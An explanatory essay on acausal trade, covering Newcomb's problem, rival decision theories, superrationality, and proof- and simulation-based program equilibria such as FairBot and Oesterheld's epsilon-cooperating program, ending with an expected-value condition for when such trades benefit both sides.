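# Acausal trade and whether rational agents can refuse it

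## What acausal trade is, and three ways of staying out of it

Acausal trade is an exchange in which two agents benefit each other without any contact, because each one's action depends on what it predicts or infers about the other. The subject belongs to decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given its beliefs and goals, and to game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The EA Forum topic page *Acausal trade* describes it as a "speculative" form of cooperation, which seems fair, since the case for it rests on thought experiments and argument.

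In a simple example, two people live on islands that no ship or signal will ever connect. One is a sculptor who wants the world to contain as many statues as possible, wherever they stand, and the other is a planter who wants the same for trees. The sculptor's island has deep soil and almost no stone, so a year's work there yields either one statue or ten trees. The planter's island has marble and almost no soil, so a year's work there yields either ten statues or one tree. The example assumes that each somehow knows all this about the other.

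If both spend the year on what they want themselves, the world gains one statue and one tree, but if each works for the other, it gains ten of each. Nothing crosses the water either way. The sculptor will never see the planter's ten statues, so the arrangement only appeals to people who care how things are in places they can't visit. Armstrong (2017), in *Acausal trade*, simplifies the setting further. Each agent sits in its own room, exists only with some probability, acts only in that room, and may accept less of what it wants so that an agent in another room gets more.

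| | Planter carves statues | Planter plants a tree |
|---|---|---|
| Sculptor plants trees | 10 statues, 10 trees | 0 statues, 11 trees |
| Sculptor carves a statue | 11 statues, 0 trees | 1 statue, 1 tree |

These payoffs form a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, in which "cooperating" means working for the other person and "defecting" means working for oneself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, the game goes back to work by Flood and Dresher published in a 1952 Rand report, and Albert Tucker added the story about prison sentences so that an audience of Stanford psychologists could follow it. "One-shot" means that the players face the choice once, so neither can build a reputation or punish the other later. Whatever the planter does, the sculptor gets one more statue by carving. The planter can reason the same way about trees. If both act on that reasoning,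 each gets one and passes up ten.

### Newcomb's problem and four decision theories

In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, an agent sees a transparent box with $1,000 in it and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes or only the opaque one. Before she chooses, a predictor puts the million in the opaque box if and only if it expects her to take only that box, and then it leaves. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a version in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) in which the predictor has been right 99 per cent of the time.

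Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that an agent should choose the act with the best expected effects. An agent who follows CDT takes both boxes, because her choice can't change what is in the opaque box, and taking both gets her $1,000 more whatever it contains. The predictor has usually foreseen this and left the opaque box empty, so she usually leaves with $1,000.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that an agent should choose the act that would be the best news about how things are. If she learned that she had taken only the opaque box, she could expect a 99 per cent chance of the million, or $990,000 on average. If she learned that she had taken both, she could expect $11,000 on average, so an evidential agent takes only the opaque box.

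Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares proposed, leads to the same choice for a different reason. An FDT agent treats her decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would turn out best. The predictor worked from a model of her, so the function in effect runs twice, once in that model and once in her head. If its output is "one box", then barring error both runs produce that output, and the million is in the box.

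Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai set out in 2009, is closely related to FDT. An updateless agent chooses the policy (a rule for what to do in every situation it might face) that does best on average across those situations. It follows that policy even after learning which situation it is in. UDT and FDT are the policy-based theories because both evaluate what a decision procedure does wherever anyone runs or predicts it.

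The smoking lesion problem shows the difference between EDT and FDT. It imagines a world where smoking is harmless but a hidden lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. An agent who follows standard EDT abstains, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. An FDT agent smokes, because the lesion doesn't compute or model anybody's decision. Yudkowsky and Soares count this against EDT. They acknowledge that the agent smokes on some versions of EDT, though she then also takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. In the case of two strangers on islands, an evidential agent considers any correlation between her choice and her partner's, while an FDT agent considers only correlation that comes from the decision procedure itself.

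The same reasoning applies to the Prisoner's Dilemma. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an agent playing against a psychological twin, and both know they reason alike. Mutual cooperation pays $1,000,000 each and mutual defection pays $1,000 each. A lone defector gets $1,001,000 and the other player gets nothing. The causal agent defects because her choice has no effect on her twin and defection pays $1,000 more either way. Her twin does the same. The evidential agent cooperates because learning that she had cooperated would tell her that her twin had too. The FDT agent cooperates because she and her twin are carrying out the same reasoning, and she prefers the result when it ends in cooperation. The updateless agent cooperates because that is the better policy for both of them to follow. All four agents defect against a player whose choice has no connection with their own.

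Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, had already argued that the two puzzles are one. In his version, each prisoner can take a visible $1,000, and each receives $1,000,000 if and only if the other prisoner leaves the $1,000 alone. Each prisoner then faces Newcomb's problem, with the other prisoner as the predictor. The prisoners need not be very alike, because with these sums CDT and EDT recommend different choices once the agent thinks the match between the two choices is more than 50.05 per cent reliable. Lewis would have taken the thousand however alike the prisoners were, because he held that what a prisoner takes has no effect on whether he gets the million. The equivalence therefore doesn't settle which choice is rational, but it does mean that a person's view of Newcomb's problem largely determines their view of the islands.

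### From superrationality to trade between strangers

In June 1983, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter described in *Scientific American* a game he had set up for twenty friends. Each friend telephoned him with one letter, C or D, which counted as a move against each of the other nineteen. If two players both chose C, they earned $3 each, and if both chose D, they earned $1 each. If one chose D and the other C, the one who chose D earned $5 and the other earned nothing. Each player would therefore collect $57 if everyone chose C and $19 if everyone chose D.

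In *Metamagical Themas*, which reprints the column, Hofstadter (1985) held that C was the rational answer. He argued that if reason alone decides the choice, everyone will choose the same way, just as two schoolchildren on opposite coasts who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39. Only all-C and all-D are then possible, and all-C pays better. He called reasoners "superrational" if they count on one another to think like this, count on one another to count on it, and so on. Superrational players can still act differently from one another, because they can share a rule that involves chance. In another of his puzzles, twenty strangers can each claim a billion dollars, but nobody gets the money if more than one of them asks. He has each player ask with probability 1 in 20, which gives each a little under a 2 per cent chance of the money.

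The friends disappointed him. Fourteen defected and earned $43 each, and six cooperated and earned $15 each. Some of the cooperators had reasons that Hofstadter thought were wrong (one just didn't want an international journal to record him as a defector). This was an informal game among acquaintances and is only weak evidence, but it does show that clever people told to rely on reasoning won't all arrive at superrationality. It also shows the risk of cooperating, since any one of the six would have made $39 by switching to D if the others hadn't changed their choices. Demski notes in an encyclopaedia entry on superrationality that Hofstadter taught the concept through examples and never published a full theory of it.

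Gary Drescher, a computer scientist, tried to supply some of the missing foundation. In *Good and Real* (2006), he applied one account of choice to both Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma. His key notion, as Clark reports it in a 2006 review also titled *Good and Real*, was a "subjunctive means-end relation", a non-causal link between an act and a desired state of affairs. Drescher illustrated it with a raised hand in a 2009 talk, *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*. In a deterministic universe, the state of things a billion years ago either was or wasn't such that his hand would go up today. He can't affect that past state, but if he wants it to have been the kind that leads to a raised hand, he need only raise his hand.

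Drescher went further than Hofstadter in two ways. First, it can make sense to help one person in the hope of being helped by another, as long as the decisions run parallel. Second, it can make sense to act for the sake of something one already knows to be true. His example is a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent and the predictor fills the large box only for people who would take it alone on seeing it full. Drescher, like an updateless agent, would leave the $1,000 even when he could see the million, because people disposed to take both boxes never get to see it.

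He acknowledged that he had given intuitions in the talk rather than a formal theory, that real players are seldom as symmetric as those in the puzzle, and that he knew of no satisfactory treatment of players who are only partly rational. Clark, a sympathetic reviewer, admitted that on a first reading he did not find the argument about acting for the sake of something that is already true intuitive.

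Fox (2012) took the step from parallel reasoners to trading partners in *Acausal trade*, an entry written that March for the wiki of LessWrong, a discussion forum on rationality. Other editors have since revised it. In the current version, LessWrong's *Acausal Trade*, the partners need not be similar or want the same things. Neither has to know that the other exists, provided each can put a probability on it. In the entry's toy example, one agent values time and the other values space. Either might find itself in a world rich in what the other wants, and it could then use that world for the other's purposes, expecting the other to do the same.

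This makes the idea much more general. Hofstadter's players could infer one another's choices from their own because they were alike, but strangers need some other basis for the inference, such as simulating the partner or proving something about how it decides. The editors also class acausal trade as a special case of UDT, which looks too narrow. An evidential agent can make the same trades because her helping is evidence that her partner helps.

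### The usual argument

Pulled together from these sources, the case for trading has four premises:

1. There may be an agent, out of reach, that wants something this agent can provide and can provide something this agent wants.
2. That other agent can predict this agent's choice, or reasons so similarly that its own choice mirrors it.
3. It helps only those that it expects to help.
4. Its help, discounted for the chance that it doesn't exist or predicts badly, is worth more to this agent than the cost of helping.

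The conclusion is that this agent should help. A causal decision theorist can accept all four premises and still carve the statue, because the conclusion also depends on a theory of choice in which an agent should give weight to what its choice indicates about the partner, even when the choice doesn't affect the partner. EDT and the policy-based theories each allow some version of this reasoning, but CDT does not.

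The premises must hold for both agents, so the planter also needs grounds for thinking that the sculptor exists, predicts him and helps conditionally. LessWrong's editors add that, in practice, both agents must be clever enough to predict each other and close enough in power that the weaker one can do something the stronger one values.

One objection is that an agent could cheat by intending to cooperate until its partner has committed, then backing out. The editors reply that a good enough predictor would foresee this, so an agent that planned to cheat would lose the partner's help. This reply is only as strong as premise 2. If the predictor can detect good intentions but not a late change of mind, the agent gains by cheating.

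People do care about things they will never encounter, contrary to another objection to acausal trade. LessWrong's examples include distress at the suffering of people long dead, and worry over news that an artefact has perished in a distant country when other reports say it never existed. These examples show that such preferences are possible, which is all the argument requires, but not that any given agent has them. A sculptor who cared only about statues on her own island would gain nothing from the planter's ten.

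Premise 1 is harder to satisfy if nobody has told the agents about each other. The sculptor would then have to guess how likely it is that someone like the planter exists. The editors suggest that an artificial superintelligence might infer that others exist, since intelligence is useful for almost any goal. They propose that an agent spread its favours over possible partners in proportion to how likely each one is to exist. They also claim, without deriving it, that favours given and received will balance well enough as the agents become more intelligent.

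### Declining, blanket refusal and ignoring

Suppose the sculptor carves her statue and plants no trees. That could have come about in quite different ways.

She may have declined this particular trade after considering it. She thinks about the planter, works out what each could do for the other, and decides against it, perhaps because she doubts that he can predict her. She might have planted the trees for a more promising partner. Or she may have a policy of blanket refusal, which means she never takes part in any acausal trade, whatever its terms. A sculptor with this policy may still understand the planter perfectly well. Or she may be ignoring the whole matter. In that case she doesn't model possible partners at all, so no particular trade comes up for her to accept or reject.

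On her own island the result is the same each time, one statue and no trees. Results elsewhere may differ, because a partner in an acausal trade responds to what he predicts, which may be a policy or a habit of mind as well as a single act. If the planter can tell that a sculptor who declines would accept a slightly better bargain, he has some reason to look for one. He has no such reason if the sculptor is known to refuse everything. A sculptor who ignores other islands can't react to his terms, but he can still model her. Declining also takes more effort, because the sculptor has to reason about her partner, which the other two approaches can largely avoid.

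Staying out of the trade does not by itself make the sculptor a free rider, an agent that receives help from traders while giving none. If the planter carves only for sculptors who plant, and predicts them well, he carves no statues for her, no matter how she came to stay out. If he misjudges her, or carves for everyone, the world ends up with eleven statues and she does better than any honest trader.

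### Worse off than what?

Suppose the planter correctly predicts that the sculptor will plant nothing, so he plants his own tree. The world gains one statue, as it would have if the planter had never existed or had never taken her into account. One statue is therefore her no-partner baseline. She has lost nothing relative to that baseline, but she is nine statues short of the ten that the trade would have produced.

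People with different decision theories disagree about what trading would have brought her. A follower of EDT or FDT who trusts the planter's prediction expects planting trees to come with ten statues. A causal decision theorist holds fixed what the planter did, which was to plant a tree. On that view, if she had planted trees too, there would have been no statues, so staying out gained her one.

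Refusing leaves the sculptor at the baseline here because the planter only withholds a favour. If he had been willing to spend his year making things worse for sculptors who refuse, she could have ended up below it.

We can easily check that a sculptor who turns down a single offer from an accurate planter is no worse off than if she had no partner. It is less obvious whether this holds for an agent that has ruled out every trade in advance, has never looked for a partner, or faces a partner that makes threats. Where it does hold, we still have to ask whether a rational agent would settle for one statue when it could have had ten.

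## How one agent's choice can depend on another's without contact

In the islands example, the prospect of statues gives the sculptor a reason to plant trees only if the planter is more likely to carve them when she plants. Let q1 be the probability that he helps if she helps, and q0 the probability that he helps if she doesn't. The difference, q1 minus q0, measures how much his choice depends on hers. It is 1 if he always does as she does, and 0 if he is equally likely to help either way, in which case planting trees gains her nothing.

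No signal passes between the islands, so the dependence has to come from what the two agents have in common or know about each other. Game theorists and logicians have mostly studied this with computer programs, because a program's code determines what it will do. Suppose the sculptor and the planter each write a program to make the choice for them. Each program reads the other's source code and then outputs C (cooperate) or D (defect). As in the island example, each agent gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 11 and the other gets 0.

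### Two copies of one program

If both players run the same program on the same input, and the program uses no random numbers, their outputs match. The dependence between their choices is then perfect, even though neither copy has to read or predict the other. Hofstadter hoped for something like this among his twenty friends, but they were not copies of one another. Caspar Oesterheld, a computer scientist who studies games between programs, told Filan (2026), in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, that it is hard to judge how similar two people are, even brothers, whereas having several copies of one program is quite normal.

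A program can also check whether its opponent is similar to it and help only if it is. In the 1980s, J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee each described a program that cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls it CliqueBot. If the planter submits CliqueBot, the sculptor gets 10 by submitting it too and at most 1 by submitting anything else. The same is true for the planter, so neither can gain by switching alone, which makes the pair a Nash equilibrium. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz gave the name "program equilibrium" to a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs.

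CliqueBot is brittle. If the sculptor's copy has one extra space in it, the two programs defect against each other, although the difference is trivial. Two strangers who had never discussed what to write would be unlikely to produce the same text.

Tennenholtz also showed that programs like this can sustain a wide range of outcomes. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, as Oesterheld explained to Filan, they can sustain any outcome that is at least as good for both players as mutual defection. For instance, the planter's program might always cooperate while the sculptor's cooperates 60 per cent of the time. With the islands' payoffs, the sculptor would average 10.4 and the planter 6. The planter would accept this because any other program would get him at most 1. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium. So reading each other's code makes cooperation possible, but it doesn't guarantee that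 the players will cooperate or split the gains evenly.

Similarity can support cooperation even when it is only partial and the agents can't see much of each other. In *Similarity-Based Cooperative Equilibrium*, each agent sees one noisy number that measures how different the two of them are, and cooperates if the number is below a threshold it has chosen. An agent that lowers its threshold to defect more often also becomes less like its partner, so its partner defects more often too. In the paper's worked example, the partner's defection rises half as fast as the agent's own. At that rate, defecting is a bad idea on the islands, where each defection leaves the defector 1 better off and the other player 10 worse off.

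### Running the other program

A planter who has a copy of the sculptor's program could run it, and his own program could then cooperate if hers cooperates and defect if hers defects. If the sculptor knows this, she is choosing between mutual cooperation, worth 10, and mutual defection, worth 1.

This method breaks down if both players use it:

1. The planter's program runs the sculptor's program to see what it will do.
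2. The simulated sculptor's program can't answer until it has run the planter's program.
3. That simulated planter's program can't answer until it has run the sculptor's program, and so on.

Every level waits for the one below it and there is no lowest level, so neither program ever outputs anything.

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, fixes this with a small change. His program cooperates with a small probability, ε, without simulating its opponent. Otherwise it simulates the opponent and copies what the opponent does. When two of these programs meet, each level of simulation has a chance ε of being the last, so the chain is certain to end eventually. The program at the bottom cooperates, the one above copies it, and so on up to the two real programs. They therefore always cooperate, however small ε is.

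With a smaller ε, however, the program takes longer to run. If ε is 1 per cent, the chain runs through 99 simulations on average. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. In Oesterheld's program, the earlier rounds take place only in simulation.

The program also loses a little to defectors. Against a program that always defects, it still cooperates 1 per cent of the time, so it averages 0.99 and the defector averages 1.1. But the defector would have got 10 by cooperating. For a sculptor facing such a program, q1 is 1 and q0 is 0.01, so the dependence is still 0.99.

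This is harder with more than two players. A program that simulates two opponents starts two new simulations at every level, and the simulations multiply faster than a small ε can stop them. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) studies programs that deal with this by passing the same list of random numbers to every simulation, so that all the simulations stop at the same depth. The best results require the real players to share that list as well. Oesterheld told Filan that without a shared list, two players may simulate a third and reach different conclusions about whether she defected, which makes it hard for them to respond together. This is a limitation for acausal trade, because agents on separate islands have nobody to give them a common list.

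### Proving what the other program does

An agent can also reason about its partner's code without running it. Barasz and colleagues describe a program called FairBot that searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. The proofs are in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that can also be used to state and prove facts about programs.

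| FairBot's opponent | What happens | FairBot gets | Opponent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DefectBot, which always defects | Both defect | 1 | 1 |
| CooperateBot, which always cooperates | Both cooperate | 10 | 10 |
| FairBot | Both cooperate | 10 | 10 |

DefectBot never cooperates, so if arithmetic is sound (it proves only true statements), there is no proof that DefectBot will cooperate, and FairBot defects. DefectBot is a simple model of an agent that always refuses. It gets 1, the same as its no-partner baseline, because FairBot only withholds help. DefectBot is an equally good model of a sculptor who ignores other islands, since FairBot responds to what its opponent will do, not why.

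CooperateBot's code ignores its input and outputs C. FairBot quickly proves that it will cooperate, and cooperates in return.

Two FairBots will cooperate with each other, but this is much less obvious. Each one cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which seems to lead to the same endless regress that stopped the simulators. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two FairBots would do, and that all of them either guessed wrong or gave an invalid argument for the right answer.

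The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. By Löb's theorem, for any statement S, a formal system that can prove "if there is a proof of S, then S is true" can also prove S itself.

This is surprising because the sentence in quotation marks looks harmless. Critch illustrates it with the Riemann Hypothesis, an unproved conjecture. Most people would accept that if arithmetic proves the hypothesis, then the hypothesis is true. But if arithmetic could prove that claim about itself, then by Löb's theorem it could also prove the hypothesis, even if the hypothesis were false. So a formal system can prove that its proofs of a statement are trustworthy only if it can prove the statement anyway.

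Now let S be "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". The argument has three steps:

1. If there is a proof of S, FairBot's search will find it, and FairBot will cooperate. S will then be true.
2. Step 1 follows from FairBot's code, so arithmetic can prove it. In other words, arithmetic can prove "if there is a proof of S, then S is true".
3. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic can prove S. Both FairBots find the proof and cooperate.

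FairBot avoids the regress because a proof can describe the other program's search without carrying it out, whereas a simulator has to wait for the other program to finish. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) repeats the argument and states its one assumption about the proof system, which is again soundness.

Barasz and colleagues credit the result to Vladimir Slepnev and also prove it for two FairBots with different code. Each FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will. A proof that both will cooperate includes a proof about each, so if such a proof exists, both cooperate, and Löb's theorem applies as before. The FairBots can also use different formal systems, within limits. They therefore avoid CliqueBot's problems with differences in spacing and programming language.

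The same argument from Löb's theorem can lead to mutual defection as well as mutual cooperation. If we swap "cooperate" and "defect" in FairBot, we get a program that defects if it can prove that its opponent defects, and cooperates otherwise. Two of these programs defect against each other. Filan suggested to Oesterheld that FairBot sets up something like a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which case its designer should choose one with a good outcome.

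Another weakness of FairBot is that it checks whether its partner will help, but not whether that help depends on FairBot's own. CooperateBot helps no matter what, so its dependence is 0. FairBot could get 11 from it by not helping, but it helps and gets 10.

Barasz and colleagues therefore propose PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against DefectBot. It looks for this second proof in a slightly stronger system, which adds the assumption that arithmetic is consistent. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, but it defects against CooperateBot and collects 11. Barasz and colleagues argue that this is no meaner than refusing to infect your friends with a cold to repay the virus for not mutating into something worse.

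PrudentBot has to check how its opponent treats a third party, DefectBot, because the opponent's behaviour towards PrudentBot isn't informative enough. FairBot acts just like CooperateBot once it has proved that its partner will cooperate. Barasz and colleagues prove that an agent of this general kind can't cooperate with FairBot and defect against CooperateBot if it considers only how they treat it. Oesterheld has some doubts about PrudentBot's test. An agent needs to know whether its partner would still help if the agent itself defected, and the partner's treatment of DefectBot is only a rough guide to that. He also pointed out to Filan that a program that seems to cooperate unconditionally could be part of somebody's test, in which case exploiting it might be a mistake.

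### Payor's lemma

James Payor found a simpler result that can serve the same purpose as Löb's theorem. Let x be the statement "everyone in the group cooperates", and let □x mean "there is a proof of x". In *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, Critch calls a group trustworthy if it will cooperate whenever there is a proof that it will, or □x → x. Payor's lemma states that if we can prove □(□x → x) → x, then we can prove x. In other words, if a group cooperates whenever there is a proof that it is trustworthy, then it cooperates.

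The proof takes six lines, each of which the system itself can prove:

1. x → (□x → x). If the group cooperates, it is trustworthy. This is true by logic alone, because if x is true then "x if anything" is true.
2. □x → □(□x → x). If there is a proof that the group cooperates, there is a proof that it is trustworthy. This follows from line 1.
3. □(□x → x) → x. If there is a proof that the group is trustworthy, it cooperates. This is the assumption.
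4. □x → x. The group is trustworthy. This follows from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□x → x). There is a proof that the group is trustworthy, namely lines 1 to 4.
6. x. The group cooperates. This follows from lines 3 and 5.

Löb's theorem needs a specially built sentence that refers to its own provability. Payor's lemma doesn't, but it needs agents that follow a different rule from FairBot's. FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates, whereas these agents cooperate if they can prove that the group is trustworthy. If every member follows this rule, line 3 is true of the group, and all of them cooperate.

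If one member is DefectBot, x is false and arithmetic can prove it. The claim that the group is trustworthy then amounts to the claim that arithmetic never proves such a falsehood, which means that it is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system like Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. The other members therefore never find the proof they need, and they defect, as FairBot does against an agent that always refuses to cooperate.

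The lemma may also help agents that are uncertain about each other. According to the wiki entry *Payor's Lemma*, it might have a version that works with probabilities, where Löb's theorem fails. If so, agents could cooperate based on well-founded beliefs about each other, which are the most that strangers could hope to have.

### Reasoners with limited time

The FairBot that Barasz and colleagues analyse can search through proofs of any length, which no physical machine could do. Critch dropped this assumption in a result he circulated in 2016 and published in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 2019. His version of FairBot checks every proof of up to k characters and defects if none shows that its opponent will cooperate. Two of these FairBots both defect if k is very small, because neither finds such a proof, but they cooperate once k is large enough.

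Critch reached this result by proving a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Roughly, suppose there is a statement for each value of k, and the system can prove that each statement is true if it has a proof within a length limit that depends on k. Then the system can prove all the statements beyond some value of k, as long as the limit grows fast enough with k. For an efficient proof system, growth slightly faster than the logarithm of k should be enough.

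Two agents can cooperate this way even if their code and their limits on proof length differ. Critch shows that any two agents will cooperate if each cooperates on finding a proof that the other does, both have large enough limits, and each allows itself longer proofs when its opponent's code is longer. This is a much stronger case for cooperation between strangers than CliqueBot provided. But the theorem guarantees only that some limit is large enough, and searching for proofs up to that limit could take far more computation than anyone could carry out. Barasz and colleagues acknowledge that even the finite versions of their agents might need intractably long computations.

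Limited reasoners also can't always tell an unwilling partner from one that is hard to understand. FairBot defects whenever its search fails, whether its opponent is DefectBot or a willing program with very complicated code. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that it may be impossible to prove anything about what a large neural network will output, which is partly why they prefer simulation.

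The agents don't have to use the same method. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), Oesterheld shows that his simulating program cooperates with proof-based ones. In the simplest case, the proof-based program cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". This is easy to prove about the simulating program, which either cooperates outright or copies what it sees its opponent do in simulation, so both programs cooperate.

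### If the partner can't see the choice

Critch imagines two FairBots running on computers in separate rooms and printing their answers, C (cooperate) or D (defect), at the same moment. Neither answer affects the other. A causal decision theorist might conclude that either FairBot would do better to print D, since the other would print C anyway. Critch replies that this outcome is impossible. FairBot cooperates only with programs that it can prove will cooperate, so it would not print C if the program in the other room were going to print D.

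Still, somebody had to give each FairBot the other's code. A causal decision theorist choosing which program to submit could pick FairBot on ordinary causal grounds, because the opponent will read it. The planter, on his island, has no copy of the sculptor's mind to read. If he can't see or infer her choice, why would his help depend on it?

If the partner's choice doesn't depend on the trader's, q1 equals q0 and there is no trade. The objection therefore defeats the trade wherever it applies, and an acausal trader has to show that the partner has some basis for an inference. Of the three sources, only similarity can work without any access, because two copies of a program match whether or not they have read each other. Even then, each copy needs some reason to believe that the other exists and is a copy.

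It also matters who can predict whom. Suppose the planter can predict the sculptor but she can't predict him, so prediction runs one way, as in Newcomb's problem. She has only heard that planters carve for sculptors who plant. If that is true, his choice depends heavily on hers, and she has a good reason to plant. But her choice doesn't depend on his, because she can't tell an honest planter from a dishonest one. Once he has foreseen her ten trees, he gets 10 by carving statues and 11 by growing a tree himself. A planter who cares only about trees may well grow the tree, and a sculptor who realises this has no reason to plant.

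With two-way prediction, he can't take her trees for granted, because she plants only if she predicts that he will carve. Each then has a reason to do their part. Two-way prediction also causes the endless regress, so Oesterheld's ε and Löb's theorem matter most in the very case that acausal trade needs. One-way prediction can be enough if he can bind himself in advance and she knows that he has done so. Auctions work like this, as Oesterheld noted to Filan. The seller publishes a rule for choosing the winner, and the bidders respond to it without having to reveal how they decide.

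LaVictoire, Christiano and Herreshoff (2014) treat complete access to a partner's code as the extreme case of something more common, since agents in the real world usually know a little about each other before they play. Governments, for example, have constitutions and published laws that give others some idea of how they will act. Barasz and colleagues, however, don't think their results apply directly to people, whose ability to read each other is only faintly like reading source code, and they don't consider the application to governments or companies straightforward either.

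Partial access also leaves room for deception. A reader commenting on *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* predicted that cooperation would collapse quite easily if players could sometimes fake their code, and called perfect mutual knowledge a very high bar for any real situation. Oesterheld recalled something similar in an early programming tournament, where many entrants cooperated with any program that contained certain words. As he remembered it, the winner contained the words and defected anyway. Those entrants relied on a superficial sign of cooperation, which would not have fooled FairBot.

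The hardest case for acausal trade is one in which the planter knows nothing about this particular sculptor and has only estimated, from general considerations, that perhaps 70 per cent of agents in her position would plant. If her decision is peculiar to her, it has no bearing on his estimate, and she may as well carve her statue. But if she decides by the same reasoning as most of the others, and that reasoning leads her to refuse, then most of them refuse as well, and a planter who understood the reasoning would have made a much lower estimate. On EDT or a policy-based theory, this gives her a reason to plant, though CDT rejects the inference. The strength of that reason depends on how much of her reasoning other sculptors share and how well the planter understands it, both of which would be hard to establish from an island.

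## When an acausal trade benefits both sides

A partner may not be worth trading with even if its choice depends strongly on the agent's own. It may have too little to give, want too much in return, or not exist. A simple inequality combines these considerations.

### The condition for one agent

Suppose an agent starts with 10 units of whatever it values. Helping its partner uses up c of those units, and the partner's help is worth b units to the agent. The partner exists with probability p. If it does exist, q1 is again the probability that it helps when the agent helps, and q0 is the probability that it helps when the agent doesn't.

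An agent that helps can expect to end up with 10 − c + (p × q1 × b). An agent that doesn't help can expect 10 + (p × q0 × b). The 10s cancel, so helping pays when

p × (q1 − q0) × b > c.

An agent benefits from helping only if the value of the partner's help (b), multiplied by the chance that the partner exists (p) and by the dependence, is greater than what the agent gives up by helping (c). If b is 6, c is 2, p is 0.5 and q1 is 0.9, then whether the agent benefits depends on q0.

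| | q0 = 0.1 | q0 = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent helps | 10.7 | 10.7 |
| Agent doesn't help | 10.3 | 10.9 |
| p × (q1 − q0) × b | 2.4 | 1.8 |

When q0 is 0.1, the agent gains 0.4 by helping. When q0 is 0.3, it loses 0.2 by helping, because the partner is more likely to help even if the agent doesn't. The partner is just as likely to reward help in both cases. The loss is easy to miss because an agent that helps still ends up with more than the 10 it started with.

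With these values of b, c and p, the dependence must exceed two thirds. If p were a third or less, helping wouldn't leave the agent better off even if the partner always matched the agent's choice. The condition is much easier to meet in the islands case. The sculptor gives up one statue to plant trees, and the planter's help is worth ten to her, so if she is sure that he exists, any dependence above 0.1 is enough. A causal decision theorist never finds the condition satisfied, because she holds the partner's choice fixed, which makes q1 and q0 equal.

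The inequality assumes that the agent knows q1 and q0 before it chooses. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, argues that estimating and choosing can't be fully separated. To judge how a similar agent would respond, an agent has to work out where its own kind of reasoning leads, while the other agent is trying to do the same. Committing to respond to the other agent in a certain way may also change the estimate. The condition still identifies which quantities matter, but the agent may have to make part of its decision before it can estimate them.

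### The partner's condition

The partner has to meet the same condition, based on what it would give up, what it would gain and its own probabilities. Each agent does the calculation in its own units, so neither has to decide how many trees a statue is worth.

The two conditions affect each other. Suppose the agent gives up 2 to help, but its help is worth only 4 to the partner. If the partner would also give up 2 by helping, and has a p of 0.5 and a dependence of 0.8, its expected gain from helping is 0.5 × 0.8 × 4 = 1.6. This is less than 2, so it doesn't help. An agent that understood this would have no grounds for setting q1 at 0.9, so it wouldn't help either. At these probabilities, each agent must receive help worth more than 2.5 times what it gives up.

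The agents may also disagree about how likely each of them is to exist. Armstrong notes in a follow-up post on LessWrong that an agent may work out which partners would suit it best, then realise that those partners would think agents like it are rare and so would see little reason to do anything for it.

### What has to be true of the world

For both conditions to hold, the agents must differ in their values or their resources. The sculptor and the planter differ in both. Two sculptors with identical islands would gain nothing by trading, because each would carve statues anyway. But different resources aren't essential. Treutlein points out that a goal may have diminishing returns in any one place. The first few trees on the sculptor's island might then add more to the planter's goal than a few more on the planter's own island, even if both islands had the same soil.

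Agents give up the least in a trade when their goals barely compete. In Armstrong's example on LessWrong, one agent likes staples, another likes green things, and both can make green staples. When goals are opposed, as when one agent wants more green in the world and another wants less, the most that either can offer may be to stop working against the other.

In each agent's condition, b is the benefit the other agent can provide. If the other agent is very weak, b may be close to zero.

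For both sides to benefit, each agent must care about what happens out of its reach and have goals that a distant partner can advance. Some goals are much easier to advance than others. An agent that wants as many happy people as possible is easy to trade with, because a partner anywhere can add some. An agent that wants high average happiness is much harder to help, since extra people can lower the average. Armstrong describes an agent that wants a network in which every node knows every other node's name. A distant partner can't advance this goal, because its nodes could never learn the names in the first network.

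Finally, each agent must predict well enough both what the other wants and what it will do. Simple goals are easier to guess, and common goals are more likely to have other agents working toward them.

Some of these requirements are hard to meet together. The best evidence about another agent's choice comes from similarity, but very similar agents tend to want the same things. *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* (Chi and Aldred, 2024) makes this point about near-copies of ourselves in parallel branches of the universe, which exist under one interpretation of quantum mechanics. We might have strong evidence about what they would do but little to trade with them. The most promising partner reasons like the agent but has different goals.

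### Armstrong's rooms

So far, each agent has either helped or not, but in Armstrong's model of agents in separate rooms, each agent also chooses how much to help. Each has its own utility function, a numerical measure of how well its goals are met, and can give up some of its own utility to increase another agent's. It may not know how many rooms there are or what the other agents want.

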